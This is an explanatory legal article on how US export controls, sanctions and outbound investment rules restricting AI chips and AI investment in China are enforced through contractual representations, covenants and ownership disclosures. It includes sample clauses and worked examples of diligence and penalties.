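# Enforcing AI chip export controls and AI investment restrictions through contracts

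## What is restricted, who is bound, and where contracts come in

Export controls and investment restrictions on artificial intelligence (AI) are laws that limit who may obtain the advanced chips, rented computing power and capital needed to build AI systems. The United States has the most extensive set and aims it mainly at China. It has three sets of rules. The Commerce Department runs export controls, and the Treasury Department runs sanctions and the newer outbound rules, which cover American investment abroad.

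Officials see only some of the deals these laws affect. A chip maker has to find out who its distributor sells to, and a venture investor has to find out what AI models a start-up trains. Each usually asks, then writes the answer into a contract as a promise. The distributor may have to get the same promise from its own customers, and so on down the chain. Much of the enforcement of AI restrictions consists of such promises.

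### What each body of law covers

Export controls follow the item. An advanced AI chip stays under American control after it leaves the country, so a distributor in a third country who ships it on to China (a re-export) can break U.S. law. The controls also cover some chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The Commerce Department defines the restricted AI chips by their performance, under the classification number 3A090, and a seller needs its licence to send them to China. When the Biden administration restricted such exports in October 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the aim was to limit China's "access to advanced semiconductors that could fuel breakthroughs in artificial intelligence", according to Mondaq's *Treasury Proposes Rule To Limit Outbound Investments In AI And Other Technologies* (2024). The department also publishes the Entity List, which names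 foreign parties that need a licence for controlled items, including many items that other buyers in the same country can get without one. The department therefore examines some chip sales in advance, but only those that a seller brings to it. After the chips ship, the seller has little to rely on except the buyer's promises.

Sanctions depend on who the other party is. Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control publishes the SDN List (for "Specially Designated Nationals"). U.S. persons must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed party, and may not deal with that party at all. These prohibitions are called primary sanctions because they govern a state's own people and dealings within its jurisdiction. Secondary sanctions, which threaten foreigners over dealings elsewhere, are a separate instrument. Primary sanctions have no technical threshold for AI, so a U.S. cloud company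 may not rent a listed customer even one old processor.

The outbound investment rules, in force since 2 January 2025, bind U.S. persons. These are American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under U.S. law and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. A U.S. parent is also responsible for the foreign companies and funds it controls. President Biden's August 2023 executive order, which underlies the rules, reflects concern about the benefits that accompany American money. U.S. Treasury's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)* (2024) lists these as standing and prominence, managerial help, access to networks of investors and talent, and easier access to further financing.

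The outbound rules apply to certain types of transaction when the target is a "covered foreign person", meaning a company that has defined ties to mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau and works on a listed technology (semiconductors, quantum technology or AI). The covered types include buying shares or rights to shares, lending on terms that resemble ownership, entering a joint venture, building or expanding operations in China, and some investments in foreign funds. Buying publicly traded shares is generally exempt. Licensing, consulting and procurement contracts are not covered unless the parties use them for evasion. An American company must therefore consider export controls when it sells chips to a Chinese laboratory, and the outbound rules if it invests in one.

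Both must consider sanctions, and complying with one regime is no defence under another. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) gives the example of an investor who relies on a general licence from the sanctions office but must still comply with the outbound rules.

### The AI tiers in the current outbound rules

The current U.S. Treasury regulation sorts AI investments into the following three tiers, based on what the target's AI systems are for and how much computation was used to train them.

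| Tier | By use | By training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Systems designed exclusively for, or that the developer intends for, military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use | More than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences |
| Notifiable | Other systems designed for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use; systems that the developer intends for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | More than 10^23 operations |
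| Outside the rules | Any other use | 10^23 operations or fewer |

A system falls in a tier if it meets either test. The operations are the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs during training. A company with 1,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would pass 10^23 operations in a little over a day, 10^24 in under twelve days and 10^25 after about 116 days. The lower threshold therefore covers a fairly modest training run, and the upper one was meant for large models.

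The tests based on use depend partly on the developer's intent. If a system's design serves both military and civilian purposes, an investment in its developer is notifiable, but it becomes prohibited if the developer intends the military use. Companies that adapt someone else's model can also count as developers. Treasury gives the example of a company that removes the safeguards from a third-party model. Fine-tuning such a model strictly for internal, non-commercial use generally does not trigger the notification duty. Investors can look up almost none of this, because few companies publish the computation used to train each model and none is likely to announce that it intends to sell to an intelligence service.

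The rules treat chips in a similar way. They prohibit investment in companies that design chips at or above the performance limits in 3A090, the same limits the export controls use, and in companies that make logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below. Investment in most other chip design, manufacture and packaging is notifiable. An investment that would otherwise be notifiable becomes prohibited if the target is on the Entity List, the SDN List or one of several related lists.

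Notifying means filing a form with Treasury within 30 days after the deal closes. A filer should expect Treasury to acknowledge receipt, but not to approve or reject the deal. When Treasury wrote the rules, it assumed 318 notifications a year to estimate the paperwork involved. It has received about 100 in roughly 21 months, according to U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), which is less than a fifth of that rate. Investors may have avoided these deals, used an exception, or failed to report. Treasury says it has been monitoring deals that were potentially prohibited or that nobody notified.

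When Treasury issued the rules, the maximum civil penalty was the greater of $368,136 and twice the value of the transaction. Treasury can also force an investor to sell. It imposed its first penalty in July 2026. An American company paid $200,000 for failing to notify Treasury of a $92,478 investment that its Chinese subsidiary had made in a Chinese AI company (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Treasury Department Releases Proposed Rule Significantly Expanding US Outbound Investment Restrictions*, 2026).

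### The October 2026 proposal

The current rules rest on an executive order, which a later president could revoke. Congress gave the programme a basis in statute with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (the COINS Act), which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act requires final regulations within 450 days, by 13 March 2027. Treasury published proposed regulations on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. The current rules apply until the new ones take effect, and the new ones would not be retroactive.

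For AI, the proposal would replace the three tiers with one prohibition. U.S. persons could not make a covered investment in any covered foreign person that develops an AI system, whatever the system's size or purpose. The proposal calls such systems "super intelligence", or SI, but only because a September 2026 executive order told agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". The definition includes ordinary generative models, the applications and software agents that run on them, industrial robots and self-driving cars. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) points out that building a product that extends the capability of a third-party model would count as development, and that a holding company that directs an affiliate's AI work could itself be a developer. The firm expects the ban to reach most China-based companies with an AI-enabled product.

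Treasury's reason is that no single benchmark or threshold now separates advanced models from the rest, and that end uses have become harder to isolate. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) also reads the change as a concession that the technology moves too fast for a single threshold. That is a fair argument against a fixed count of operations, but a weaker one for having no lower tier at all. An analysis in the National Law Review (2026) notes that the COINS Act does not require this result, since it lets Treasury set technical parameters for both prohibited and notifiable AI. The analysis predicts that the choice will draw substantial comment, so the final text may well differ.

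The proposal would not restrict every investment, because it keeps the exemption for publicly traded securities. An American could still buy shares in a listed Chinese AI company. The restrictions would mainly affect private deals, such as venture rounds, stakes bought before a flotation, and investments that come with a board seat. A new exemption for small investments, up to $50,000 over twelve months, would apply only to notifiable deals, so it would not cover AI investments.

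Outside AI, the proposal adds biotechnology and hypersonic systems to the restricted sectors. It also adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries of concern, though existing sanctions already rule out most American investment there. The proposal widens the tests for which companies count as Chinese, so that a company's principal place of business could be where its main activities are as well as where its managers sit. Rhodium Group thinks Treasury is responding to the case of Manus AI, a start-up that moved its legal home to Singapore, leaving officials struggling to justify a review of an American venture firm's investment in it.

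Other governments have gone less far. In January 2025, the European Commission recommended that EU member states review their companies' investments abroad in chips, AI and quantum technology. The United Kingdom has considered outbound investment measures, and China is also building up outbound restrictions.

### Why the investor has to ask

Treasury has declined to publish a list of covered foreign persons comparable to the SDN List, which banks can search for sanctioned customers, and it does not review transactions case by case. The U.S. person making an investment must therefore decide alone whether the target, such as a Chinese software company, is a covered foreign person and whether the deal is prohibited, notifiable or outside the rules. The law holds that person to what a reasonable inquiry would have turned up. U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) includes,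 among the factors Treasury will weigh in judging that inquiry, the contractual representations that the investor obtained or tried to obtain from the target.

Treasury's proposal would give investors a little help, but they would still have to decide for themselves how the rules apply to a deal. National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026) describes confidential feedback for parties who are unsure about a deal, anonymised public guidance, a channel for the public to submit evidence about particular companies, and a possible public database. Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) explains that the COINS Act authorises the database but does not require it. Treasury could decline to give feedback, and any feedback it gave would not be binding on it. It would also consider only an actual, prospective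 deal whose material terms are already in a binding document, so the parties would have to sign before asking. A careful investor would therefore want the contract to include a way out if the feedback is unfavourable.

Contracts are also useful because the outbound rules place few duties on the Chinese company receiving the investment, which is usually not a U.S. person. Provisions on matters such as misrepresentation and evasion can apply to it, but the rules don't require it to count its training operations, keep records of them or tell anyone about them. The company has to do these things for the investor only if it has agreed to in a contract.

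### The parts of a compliance clause

Suppose an American venture firm buys shares in a Chinese software company whose models are small enough to fall outside the current rules. The investment agreement might contain a clause like this one, with each part labelled:

> (*Representation*) The Company does not engage in any activity that 31 CFR Part 850 makes notifiable or prohibited, and has not trained any AI system using more than 10^23 computational operations. (*Covenant*) The Company will not begin any such activity or training without giving the Investor 30 days' written notice. (*Flow-down*) The Company will obtain the same undertakings from every subsidiary and every business it acquires, and will require each of them to do likewise. (*Right to information*) The Company will give the Investor, within ten days of a request, the records needed to verify these statements. (*Termination*)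 If any statement proves false or any undertaking is broken, the Investor may refuse to complete the purchase or, after completion, require the Company to buy back the Investor's shares. (*Indemnity*) The Company will compensate the Investor for losses that result from the breach.

A representation is a statement of fact for which the company answers if it turns out to be false. This one covers both whether an activity is notifiable and the number of operations. Whether an activity is notifiable is a legal conclusion, which a founder may get wrong in good faith. The company's engineers can calculate the number of operations, and the investor's lawyers can then draw the legal conclusion themselves. Under the proposed rules, the representation would no longer include the number, and the company would have to state that it develops no SI system at all. That statement is easier to draft, but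 far fewer companies could truthfully sign it. Disputes would shift from how much computation a model took to whether adding features to somebody else's model is "development".

A covenant is a promise about future conduct. It matters because a company outside the rules today may fall under them next year, and an investor seldom deals with a company only once. A second round of funding is a new transaction. Converting a convertible note (a loan that can turn into shares) may be one too, because the current rules require the investor to assess the purchase of the note and its later conversion separately. If the company crosses 10^23 operations between the two, an investor who knows this must file a notification.

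The flow-down extends the duty to parties that have no contract with the investor. Here it covers subsidiaries and acquired businesses. In a chip sale it would cover the next buyer, and in a data centre, the tenant's customers. But the investor can normally sue only the company it contracted with, and depends on that company to make the other parties comply.

The right to information lets the investor check on the company and helps it meet a duty that continues after closing. If a U.S. person later learns of facts that would have made the deal a covered transaction had it known them at the time, it must notify Treasury within 30 days of learning them. The notification must describe the company and its technology, and the company holds most of that information.

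A termination clause needs different wording before and after a deal closes. Before closing, the clause can let the investor withdraw, which may be necessary if the rules change after signing. When the current rules took effect, Treasury applied them based on when a deal closed, so having signed earlier gave no protection, except for certain existing commitments to funds. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer now advises investors to test pending deals and follow-on funding against both the current and the proposed rules. After closing, the investor can no longer withdraw, so the clause gives it a right to sell its shares back, which is useful if Treasury orders a divestment and no other buyer appears.

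The indemnity makes the company responsible for the cost of a breach, but the investor is still liable for the penalty and must then recover the money from a company in another country. A start-up that has already spent the investment may be unable to pay, and a penalty can exceed the sum invested, as the $200,000 fine on a stake of $92,478 did.

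## What a contractual representation proves to a regulator

Treasury can use a contractual representation as evidence of what the investor knew, whereas an indemnity settles which party pays if the representation is false. Under the current outbound rules, buying shares in a covered foreign person is a covered transaction only if the investor knew at the time of the deal that the target was one. An investor who made a proper inquiry and found nothing has not broken the rules, even if the company was already training military models.

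### How the outbound rules define knowledge

The Treasury Department's *§ 850.216* (2024) gives "knowledge" three meanings, and any one of them is enough.

- **Actual knowledge.** The investor knows that a fact exists or is substantially certain to occur, for instance because the founder has said that the company sells a targeting system to the army.
- **Awareness of a high probability.** Nobody has told the investor outright, but it has seen enough to think the fact very likely. Future events count too, so a pitch deck that budgets for a training run of 10^24 operations next spring may be enough.
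- **Reason to know.** The investor may suspect nothing at all. The law treats it as knowing what it would have learned by asking.

Reason to know matters most, and section 850.104 explains how Treasury tests for it. Officials ask whether the investor made a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" before the deal. If it did not, they may find that it had reason to know whatever an inquiry would have uncovered. Skipping the inquiry is not an offence in itself, so an investor that asks nothing and buys into a company the rules do not cover has not violated them. But it had no way to gauge the risk of a violation when it invested.

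U.S. Treasury lists seven factors that its officials will consider when they judge an inquiry:

1. the questions the investor put to the target or to another party to the deal, such as a joint venture partner;
2. the representations it obtained, or tried to obtain, about whether the target and the deal are covered;
3. its efforts to obtain and consider information that is not public;
4. the public information available, its efforts to find it, and whether its other information fits;
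5. whether it purposely avoided learning something;
6. warning signs, which may include evasive answers, silence, or a refusal to provide information or representations;
7. its use of public and commercial databases to check on the target.

Treasury can consider other factors as well, and it decides on the totality of the circumstances. It does not add up a score.

Representations appear twice in the U.S. Treasury's list of factors. An investor gets some credit for asking for one, even if the target refuses. But the refusal may also be a warning sign, which the investor may have to explain if it goes ahead. When Treasury consulted on the rules, one commenter argued that a refusal should not count as a warning sign by itself. Companies do refuse for ordinary reasons, such as a lawyer's dislike of open-ended promises. Treasury kept the factor and pointed to the totality test, which lets officials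 weigh a refusal against everything else the investor did.

Commenters also asked how much research an investor must do. Much of the public information about a Chinese company is not in English, and venture deals often close quickly. Treasury replied that the rules do not require an investor to review all public information. They do generally require it to compare the target's answers with commercial databases as well as free sources, as investors already do when they check for sanctions, bribery or litigation. One commenter proposed that Treasury consider only the information an investor already had. Treasury refused because this "could incentivize purposeful blindness". It agreed that an investor generally need not investigate people outside the deal, although the investor may have to ask about the target's owners or subsidiaries to find out whether the target itself is covered.

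### Evidence, but no safe harbour

Several commenters asked for a safe harbour that would protect investors from liability if they met a set condition, such as soliciting representations from the target or relying in good faith on its answers. A few wanted investors to satisfy the whole duty of diligence by obtaining certain representations in the investment agreement. Treasury declined these requests. Under such a safe harbour, an investor could end an investigation by producing the signed representations, regardless of what else was in its files.

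Treasury's published guidance takes a middle position. Receiving a representation confers no safe harbour. But if a reasonable inquiry turned up no other relevant information and no warning signs, the representation can indicate that the investor had no reason to know. American banks work under a similar rule when they ask a corporate customer who owns it. They may rely on the customer's answer unless they know of facts that reasonably call it into question, as National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* (2026) explains. (A fund's binding promise to a limited partner is different, because it can take the investment outside the outbound rules altogether.)

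### The same representation in two deals

Suppose an American venture firm wants to put $3 million into a Chinese company that makes image-recognition software for factories. The company represents that it has trained no model with more than 10^23 operations, and that it neither designs nor intends any system for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use. The second statement is false because a small team is building a system that it intends the army to use for guiding drones, which makes the company a prohibited target.

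In one version of the deal, the firm asks how the company trained its largest model. The engineers produce logs for 200 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second for two days, or about 3.5 × 10^22 operations in total, roughly a third of the threshold. A Chinese-speaking adviser checks the company registry, patents, job advertisements and public procurement notices, and finds only factories and two hospitals as customers, which matches the customer list. When the firm closes the deal, every document in its file is consistent with the representation. The drone project comes to light a year later. Treasury has little basis for finding that the firm had reason to know about it, and on that view the purchase was not a covered transaction.

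In the other version, the logs, the public records and the wording of the representation are the same, but the accounts show that a fifth of revenue comes from an unnamed research institute. When asked who the institute is, the founder says the contract is confidential. When asked what the software does there, he says "general image processing" and changes the subject. The firm's partners discuss on a call whether the institute might be military, decide that the representation covers them, and close the deal.

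Treasury would now have a good case. The founder's answers are the kind of evasive responses the sixth factor describes, and the partners' decision to stop asking looks like purposeful avoidance. Their call strengthens the case, because Treasury advises that discussions before a deal in which the parties consider a military use may themselves confer knowledge of what a developer intends. The representation does not help the firm much, since it shows that the firm understood the question was important and accepted a written assurance in place of an answer. The maximum fine would be $6 million, twice the value of the deal.

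The firm could have asked to read the contract under a confidentiality agreement, demanded a narrower representation that named the institute and described the project, made closing conditional on an answer, or dropped the deal. The founder may have been telling the truth about confidentiality, and Chinese law may have required it. Treasury accepts that some information is hard to obtain and suggests representations for such cases, but only "in the absence of warning signs".

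Under the October 2026 proposal, the two versions would have the same result. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that the proposed ban would replace the current tests of use and computation. The firm therefore could not buy the shares even if every customer were a factory, and questions about military customers would no longer matter for AI deals. The firm would instead have to ask whether the company develops the software or only uses someone else's, and it could probably find the answer on the company's website.

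### After the deal closes

An investor's duties are lighter after closing. It must notify Treasury within 30 days of learning new facts, but only if it has actual knowledge of them. Reason to know is not enough. Treasury chose this standard so that investors who made a reasonable inquiry at the start would not have to continue their diligence or monitor the company. In the clean-file version of the example, the firm must file a notice within 30 days of learning about the drone project. The purchase was not a covered transaction when it closed, so the notice does not make it a violation in retrospect, although officials may well want to see the original file.

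If an investor has no sign when it buys shares that the company will later move into covered work, it has no duty to prevent that change or watch for it. But if the investor is aware of a high probability of such a move, for example because the pitch deck budgets for a large training run, the purchase would be notifiable or prohibited from the beginning.

The sample clause in the previous section requires the company to warn the investor before it begins covered work and to hand over records on request. The outbound rules do not require the investor to seek that information after closing, but receiving it gives the investor actual knowledge, and the 30 days may then start to run. An investor who wanted to minimize filing duties would therefore ask for less information. Few are likely to do so, because investors want the information for commercial reasons and must make a fresh inquiry before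 the next funding round, when whatever they have already learned counts.

The rules also treat statements to the government more strictly than statements between the parties. The Treasury Department's *§ 850.101* requires anyone who has made a representation, statement or certification under the rules to tell Treasury promptly after learning of a material omission or inaccuracy in it. For example, an investor might rely on a company's figure and file a notification saying that the company's training run used 5 × 10^23 operations. If the investor later learns that the true number was 2 × 10^25, it has to correct the filing, and the correction will show that the company was in the prohibited tier.

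### Information that comes from Treasury

The proposed rules would keep most of this standard. Officials judging an investor's inquiry would also consider whether the investor took account of information Treasury had provided, including its assessments of particular targets, according to Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026). Dechert adds that Treasury recognises the limits on diligence in secondary purchases, where an investor buys from an existing shareholder and may have little access to the company.

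This would reduce the value of a representation in some deals. If Treasury has told a venture firm that it believes a company is covered, the company's signed denial will count for little. The proposal would let anyone submit evidence about a company in confidence, so some of Treasury's information may come from competitors or former employees, and the investor might have to respond to an assessment without seeing the evidence behind it. The addition concerns whether the investor considered the assessment, so the investor could in principle investigate, conclude that Treasury was wrong and proceed, but few compliance departments would approve that.

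A favourable reply to a request for feedback would not bind Treasury either. It would be useful evidence, as a representation is now, but would carry more weight because it came from the regulator.

### Export controls and sanctions

The same signed sentence can have quite different effects under the other two bodies of law.

| Regime | Does civil liability require knowledge? | Effect of a counterparty's representation |
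|---|---|---|
| Outbound rules | Yes, but reason to know is enough | Can indicate that the investor had no reason to know, if there were no warning signs |
| Export controls | Not for shipping without a licence that the item and destination require; yes for many rules that depend on the buyer's plans | The seller may generally rely on it until a red flag appears |
| Sanctions | No | No defence, but diligence can lower the penalty |

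A seller that ships a restricted chip directly to China without a licence has broken the export rules, whatever it believed. Knowledge matters in the harder cases, in which a seller ships lawfully to a buyer in a third country and the buyer sends the chips on. The Commerce Department's regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a seller's conscious disregard of facts or its wilful avoidance of them, which lawyers call wilful blindness. As an example of such avoidance, Commerce's guidance tells exporters not to instruct sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use a product.

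The same guidance gives exporters more room to rely on representations than Treasury gives investors. Unless the regulations expressly require more, an exporter who sees no red flags has no duty to verify what the customer says. Red flags are circumstances that suggest an improper destination or use, such as a buyer who declines routine installation or a freight forwarder named as the final recipient. Once one appears, the exporter must inquire and may not rely on the customer's word until it has resolved the doubt. An investor under the outbound rules must inquire whether or not anything looks wrong. The difference is smaller for AI chips than for most goods, because Commerce has published additional red flags for AI chips and expects sellers to check for them.

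Knowledge also affects the size of the penalty. Commerce officials weigh the aggravating, general and mitigating factors set out in a 2024 rule published by the eRulemaking Program.

Sanctions law is the least forgiving because it applies strict liability, which means the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can impose a civil penalty on a U.S. person who dealt with a listed party without knowing it. In January 2019 the cosmetics company e.l.f. agreed to pay $996,080 because false-eyelash kits it had bought from Chinese suppliers contained North Korean materials, although OFAC accepted that its staff did not appear to have known. A warranty from the suppliers would not have prevented the violation.

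Under OFAC's enforcement guidelines, the starting penalty depends on whether the case is egregious and whether the company disclosed it voluntarily. The company's knowledge affects the first of these, because OFAC puts particular emphasis on wilfulness, recklessness and management's awareness of the conduct when deciding whether a case is egregious. The penalty for an egregious case starts at the statutory maximum, or half that if the company disclosed it. The penalty for a non-egregious case starts at an amount scaled to the transaction, or at half the transaction's value if the company disclosed it, with a cap on each violation. Officials then adjust the figure for cooperation, a clean record and other factors. e.l.f. had disclosed the imports and OFAC judged its case non-egregious, so the calculation began at half the value of the shipments.

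OFAC may also reduce a penalty if the company already had an effective compliance programme when the violation happened. Its 2019 compliance framework describes five parts of a sound programme: management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and auditing, and training. Representations from customers and suppliers are one control among many, and a company that collected warranties but never checked them would have little evidence of testing.

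A legal opinion is more reassuring than most contractual representations, but having one did not spare GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, from a sanctions penalty. Mondaq's *OFAC Imposes Largest-Ever Penalty On Nonbank Financial Institution* recounts how the firm took $20 million from the Russian businessman Suleiman Kerimov in 2016 and went on managing the investment after OFAC listed him in 2018. GVA's lawyers wrongly advised that his interest in the investing vehicle did not exceed 50 per cent, but they also warned the firm to make sure that no sale involved him directly or indirectly. GVA knew that he still had an interest and dealt with him anyway through his nephew. In June 2025, OFAC fined the firm $215,988,868, the statutory maximum. Arnold & Porter's *OFAC Hits Venture Capital Firm With Maximum Penalty For Russia Sanctions Violations* (2025) attributes the amount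 to OFAC's findings that the conduct was egregious and that GVA had not disclosed it. The penalty also covered the firm's delay of more than two years in complying fully with a subpoena. A legal opinion can show good faith when its reader has no reason to doubt it, but GVA knew the facts that made its opinion wrong.

### Whether representations only create paper

A company that means to deceive an investor will sign whatever the investor's lawyers send it. An honest one may sign without reading closely, particularly if the clause is the same in every deal. Legal practice encourages this. Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) advised U.S. parent companies to put "standard reps and warranties" into their investment agreements. A standard clause that nearly every target signs cannot do much to separate the covered companies from the rest.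 Treasury was right to refuse the commenters who wanted a signed representation to be enough to complete diligence.

I think the objection is right about clauses that nobody follows up, but wrong about the rest. A company that must state how much computation it used for training has to have an engineer calculate the figure, and the investor can then check the calculation. In the example above, the investor learned more from the company's evasive answer about military customers than from the representation. Some companies will refuse to sign, which is also informative, but this doesn't help identify the ones prepared to lie. The same advice from Mondaq lists representations alongside screening before closing, reporting to the parent company, training and periodic audits. It warns that Treasury will count a failure to provide enough resources for such procedures against a company when setting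 a penalty.

Representations also leave a record that Treasury can obtain. National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) notes that officials can request information or use subpoenas, and that they draw on tips, public sources and other agencies. By May 2025 they had begun to question American venture investors. Torres Trade Law's *Outbound Enforcement Has Started; Treasury Contacting U.S. Investors* (2025) relays a report that they had contacted the venture firm Benchmark about its investment in Manus AI, whose $75 million funding round it had led the month before. Such an investor needs to show what it asked and what the company replied, with dates. The record can also hurt the investor. According to Mondaq's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026), Treasury's enforcement guidance has officials weigh negligence,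 intent, concealment and the seniority of the employees who knew or should have known. An email in which a partner dismisses a company's awkward answer bears on all of these.

It is still unclear how much weight a good file carries in practice. Treasury imposed its first penalty, the $200,000 fine for a missed notification, on Amidi, LLC, whose Chinese fund had invested in Noematrix, a developer of AI and robotics. Treasury found the deal through its own monitoring. The fine was a little over half the current $377,700 maximum for a deal of that size, but Treasury did not explain how it set the amount or say what, if anything, Amidi's fund had asked Noematrix. Noematrix's line of business was no secret, so the case doesn't show how Treasury would treat an investor who asked the right questions and was lied to. The prosecutions over smuggled AI chips are closer to that situation because some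 of the buyers had signed false end-use statements.

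## Ownership tests that extend a restriction to subsidiaries

A buyer can truthfully represent that it is on no government list even if a listed company owns it. If restrictions applied only to the companies a government names, a listed company could order through a new subsidiary. Sanctions, export controls and the outbound rules therefore all have ownership tests. The tests differ, so one regime can cover a company that another does not. Sellers and investors can rarely see a foreign company's full share register, so contracts ask the company to declare its owners.

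### The sanctions rule

OFAC, Treasury's sanctions office, applies a 50 per cent rule. If parties on the SDN List together own 50 per cent or more of an entity, directly or indirectly, OFAC treats that entity as listed too.

When companies own other companies, the calculation starts again at each level. The Commerce Department copied OFAC's test and explained it with an example in the Federal Register (2025). Companies A and B are both listed. A owns 35 per cent of Company C and B owns 15 per cent, which makes 50 per cent, so C counts as listed. C in turn owns 50 per cent of Company D. Because C counts as listed, all of its shares in D count, so D counts as listed too, although neither A nor B holds any D shares directly. Multiplying the percentages would give A and B a combined economic share of only 25 per cent in D.

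The chain stops at the first company in which the total falls short of the threshold. If B sells 1 per cent of C to an unlisted buyer, listed parties own only 49 per cent of C, so C is outside the rule and its shares in D no longer count. D is then outside the rule too, even if C owns all of it, which would give A and B a combined economic share of 49 per cent in D. If C instead owned 51 per cent of D and A owned the other 49 per cent, D would still be outside the rule, although A's economic share of it would be about 67 per cent.

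The restriction also does not extend to the unlisted parent of a listed company, or to the parent's other subsidiaries. A listed party's shares in a company are frozen property even if its stake is below the threshold for treating the company as listed, so an American may not buy a 10 per cent stake from a listed shareholder.

### The Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025, Commerce used a narrower test for the Entity List. The restrictions covered a listed company's branches because they were legally the same company. Separately incorporated subsidiaries were "legally distinct", and the restrictions did not apply to them unless Commerce listed them by name. Even a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia could fall outside the restrictions if it was separately incorporated. Commerce kept adding subsidiaries to the list, but listed companies could keep forming new ones.

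The department's Bureau of Industry and Security replaced this test with OFAC's in the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. The rule covered companies organised outside the United States that were at least half owned by parties on the Entity List, the Military End-User List or certain parts of the SDN List. Commerce chose the same threshold as OFAC so that exporters could reuse their existing sanctions checks.

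An affiliate takes on the strictest conditions that apply to any of its listed owners. In Commerce's example, listed owner A needs a licence for every item under U.S. control, and officials presume they will refuse it. Listed owner B needs one only for items on the department's control list, and officials review each application on its merits. Their affiliate C is subject to A's conditions, and would be even if their stakes were reversed, with A holding 15 per cent and B 35. An affiliate is also subject to a rule that extends U.S. controls to certain foreign-made goods if any of its listed owners is.

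The rule also added a warning sign, Red Flag 29, for exporters that know a customer has a listed owner. The exporter must determine the percentage that owner holds or, if it can't, obtain a licence or find an exception that applies. Suppose a server maker knows that a listed Chinese company holds shares in a Mexican distributor, but the distributor will not disclose how many. The server maker would have to apply for a licence as if it were selling to the Chinese company. Its application would name the listed owner and explain why it could not establish the percentage. If officials then found that the stake was below half, they would return the application with a note that no licence was needed. National Law Review cites guidance under which Commerce may find that an exporter that went ahead without applying knew a violation was about to occur.

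Commerce enforces the rule by strict liability, so an exporter can be liable even if it does not know that its customer has a listed owner. Commerce expected the rule to produce only 245 more licence applications a year, but exporters would have to check the ownership of far more customers than that. Commerce argues that exporters should already be doing these checks for sanctions. That argument is reasonable for banks and multinationals but weaker for smaller exporters, since the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) notes that mainly larger international companies had been paying for screening tools with ownership data.

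### The suspension

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. On 30 October 2025, the United States and China agreed a trade truce in Busan, South Korea. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), Washington suspended the rule and Beijing, in exchange, suspended its export controls on rare earth minerals. Commerce's notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, after which it would return automatically.

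In September 2026, the two governments extended the truce by two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the notice that followed, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), on 9 November. The notice gives no reason for the extension and says that Commerce has not yet considered the public comments on the rule. Its summary says the suspension runs "through" 10 January 2027, but the line giving the legal dates says "until" that day. An exporter with a shipment due that day should assume the rule is back in force.

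The "legally distinct" test applies again for now, as Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that the duty under Red Flag 29 continues despite the suspension. This is hard to reconcile with the suspension notices, which cover the amendments to the part of the regulations that contains Red Flag 29. The general duty to resolve warning signs does continue, and a listed shareholder may well be a warning sign.

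If the rule returns unchanged, it will be stricter than it was in 2025, when a temporary licence exempted most sales to affiliates in closely allied countries and to joint ventures with partners from the United States or those countries. That licence was set to expire in late 2025, so Commerce would have to issue a new one to restore the exemption.

The suspension probably matters less for the most advanced AI chips than for older processors and other equipment. Sellers of those chips already need a licence if the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau, China or another country under a U.S. arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses the same headquarters test for data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power. Some AI providers also ban customers by ownership under their own terms. The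 remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, also requires a licence to send the chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the seller meets reporting requirements. Elsewhere, sellers need a licence for a wholly owned subsidiary of a Chinese company even if the parent is not on the Entity List. The Affiliates Rule would add companies with a less obvious parent, such as a South Korean joint venture split equally between a Chinese company on the Entity List and a local one.

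### What the contract has to ask

Company C in Commerce's example could truthfully sign a statement that "no listed party owns 50 per cent or more of the Buyer", because A owns 35 per cent and B owns 15. Company D could go further and state that no listed party appears on its share register. A useful clause asks for the separate holdings:

> Schedule 1 names every person on the Entity List, the Military End-User List or the SDN List that owns any interest in the Buyer, directly or through other companies, and gives the percentage held at each level. No other such person owns any interest. The Buyer will tell the Seller of any change before it takes effect, and the Seller may suspend deliveries until it has reviewed the change.

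With the percentages at each level, the seller can do the calculation itself. The covenant about changes matters because a sale of 1 per cent can bring a company under the rule or take it out. The right to suspend deliveries also protects the seller if the law changes. Commerce's Affiliates Rule took effect a day before it appeared in the Federal Register. The rule allowed goods already in transit to go ahead if they arrived by 29 October, but it did not exempt orders signed but not yet shipped. Crowell & Moring advises exporters to revise their ownership checks, end-user certificates and contract terms before January.

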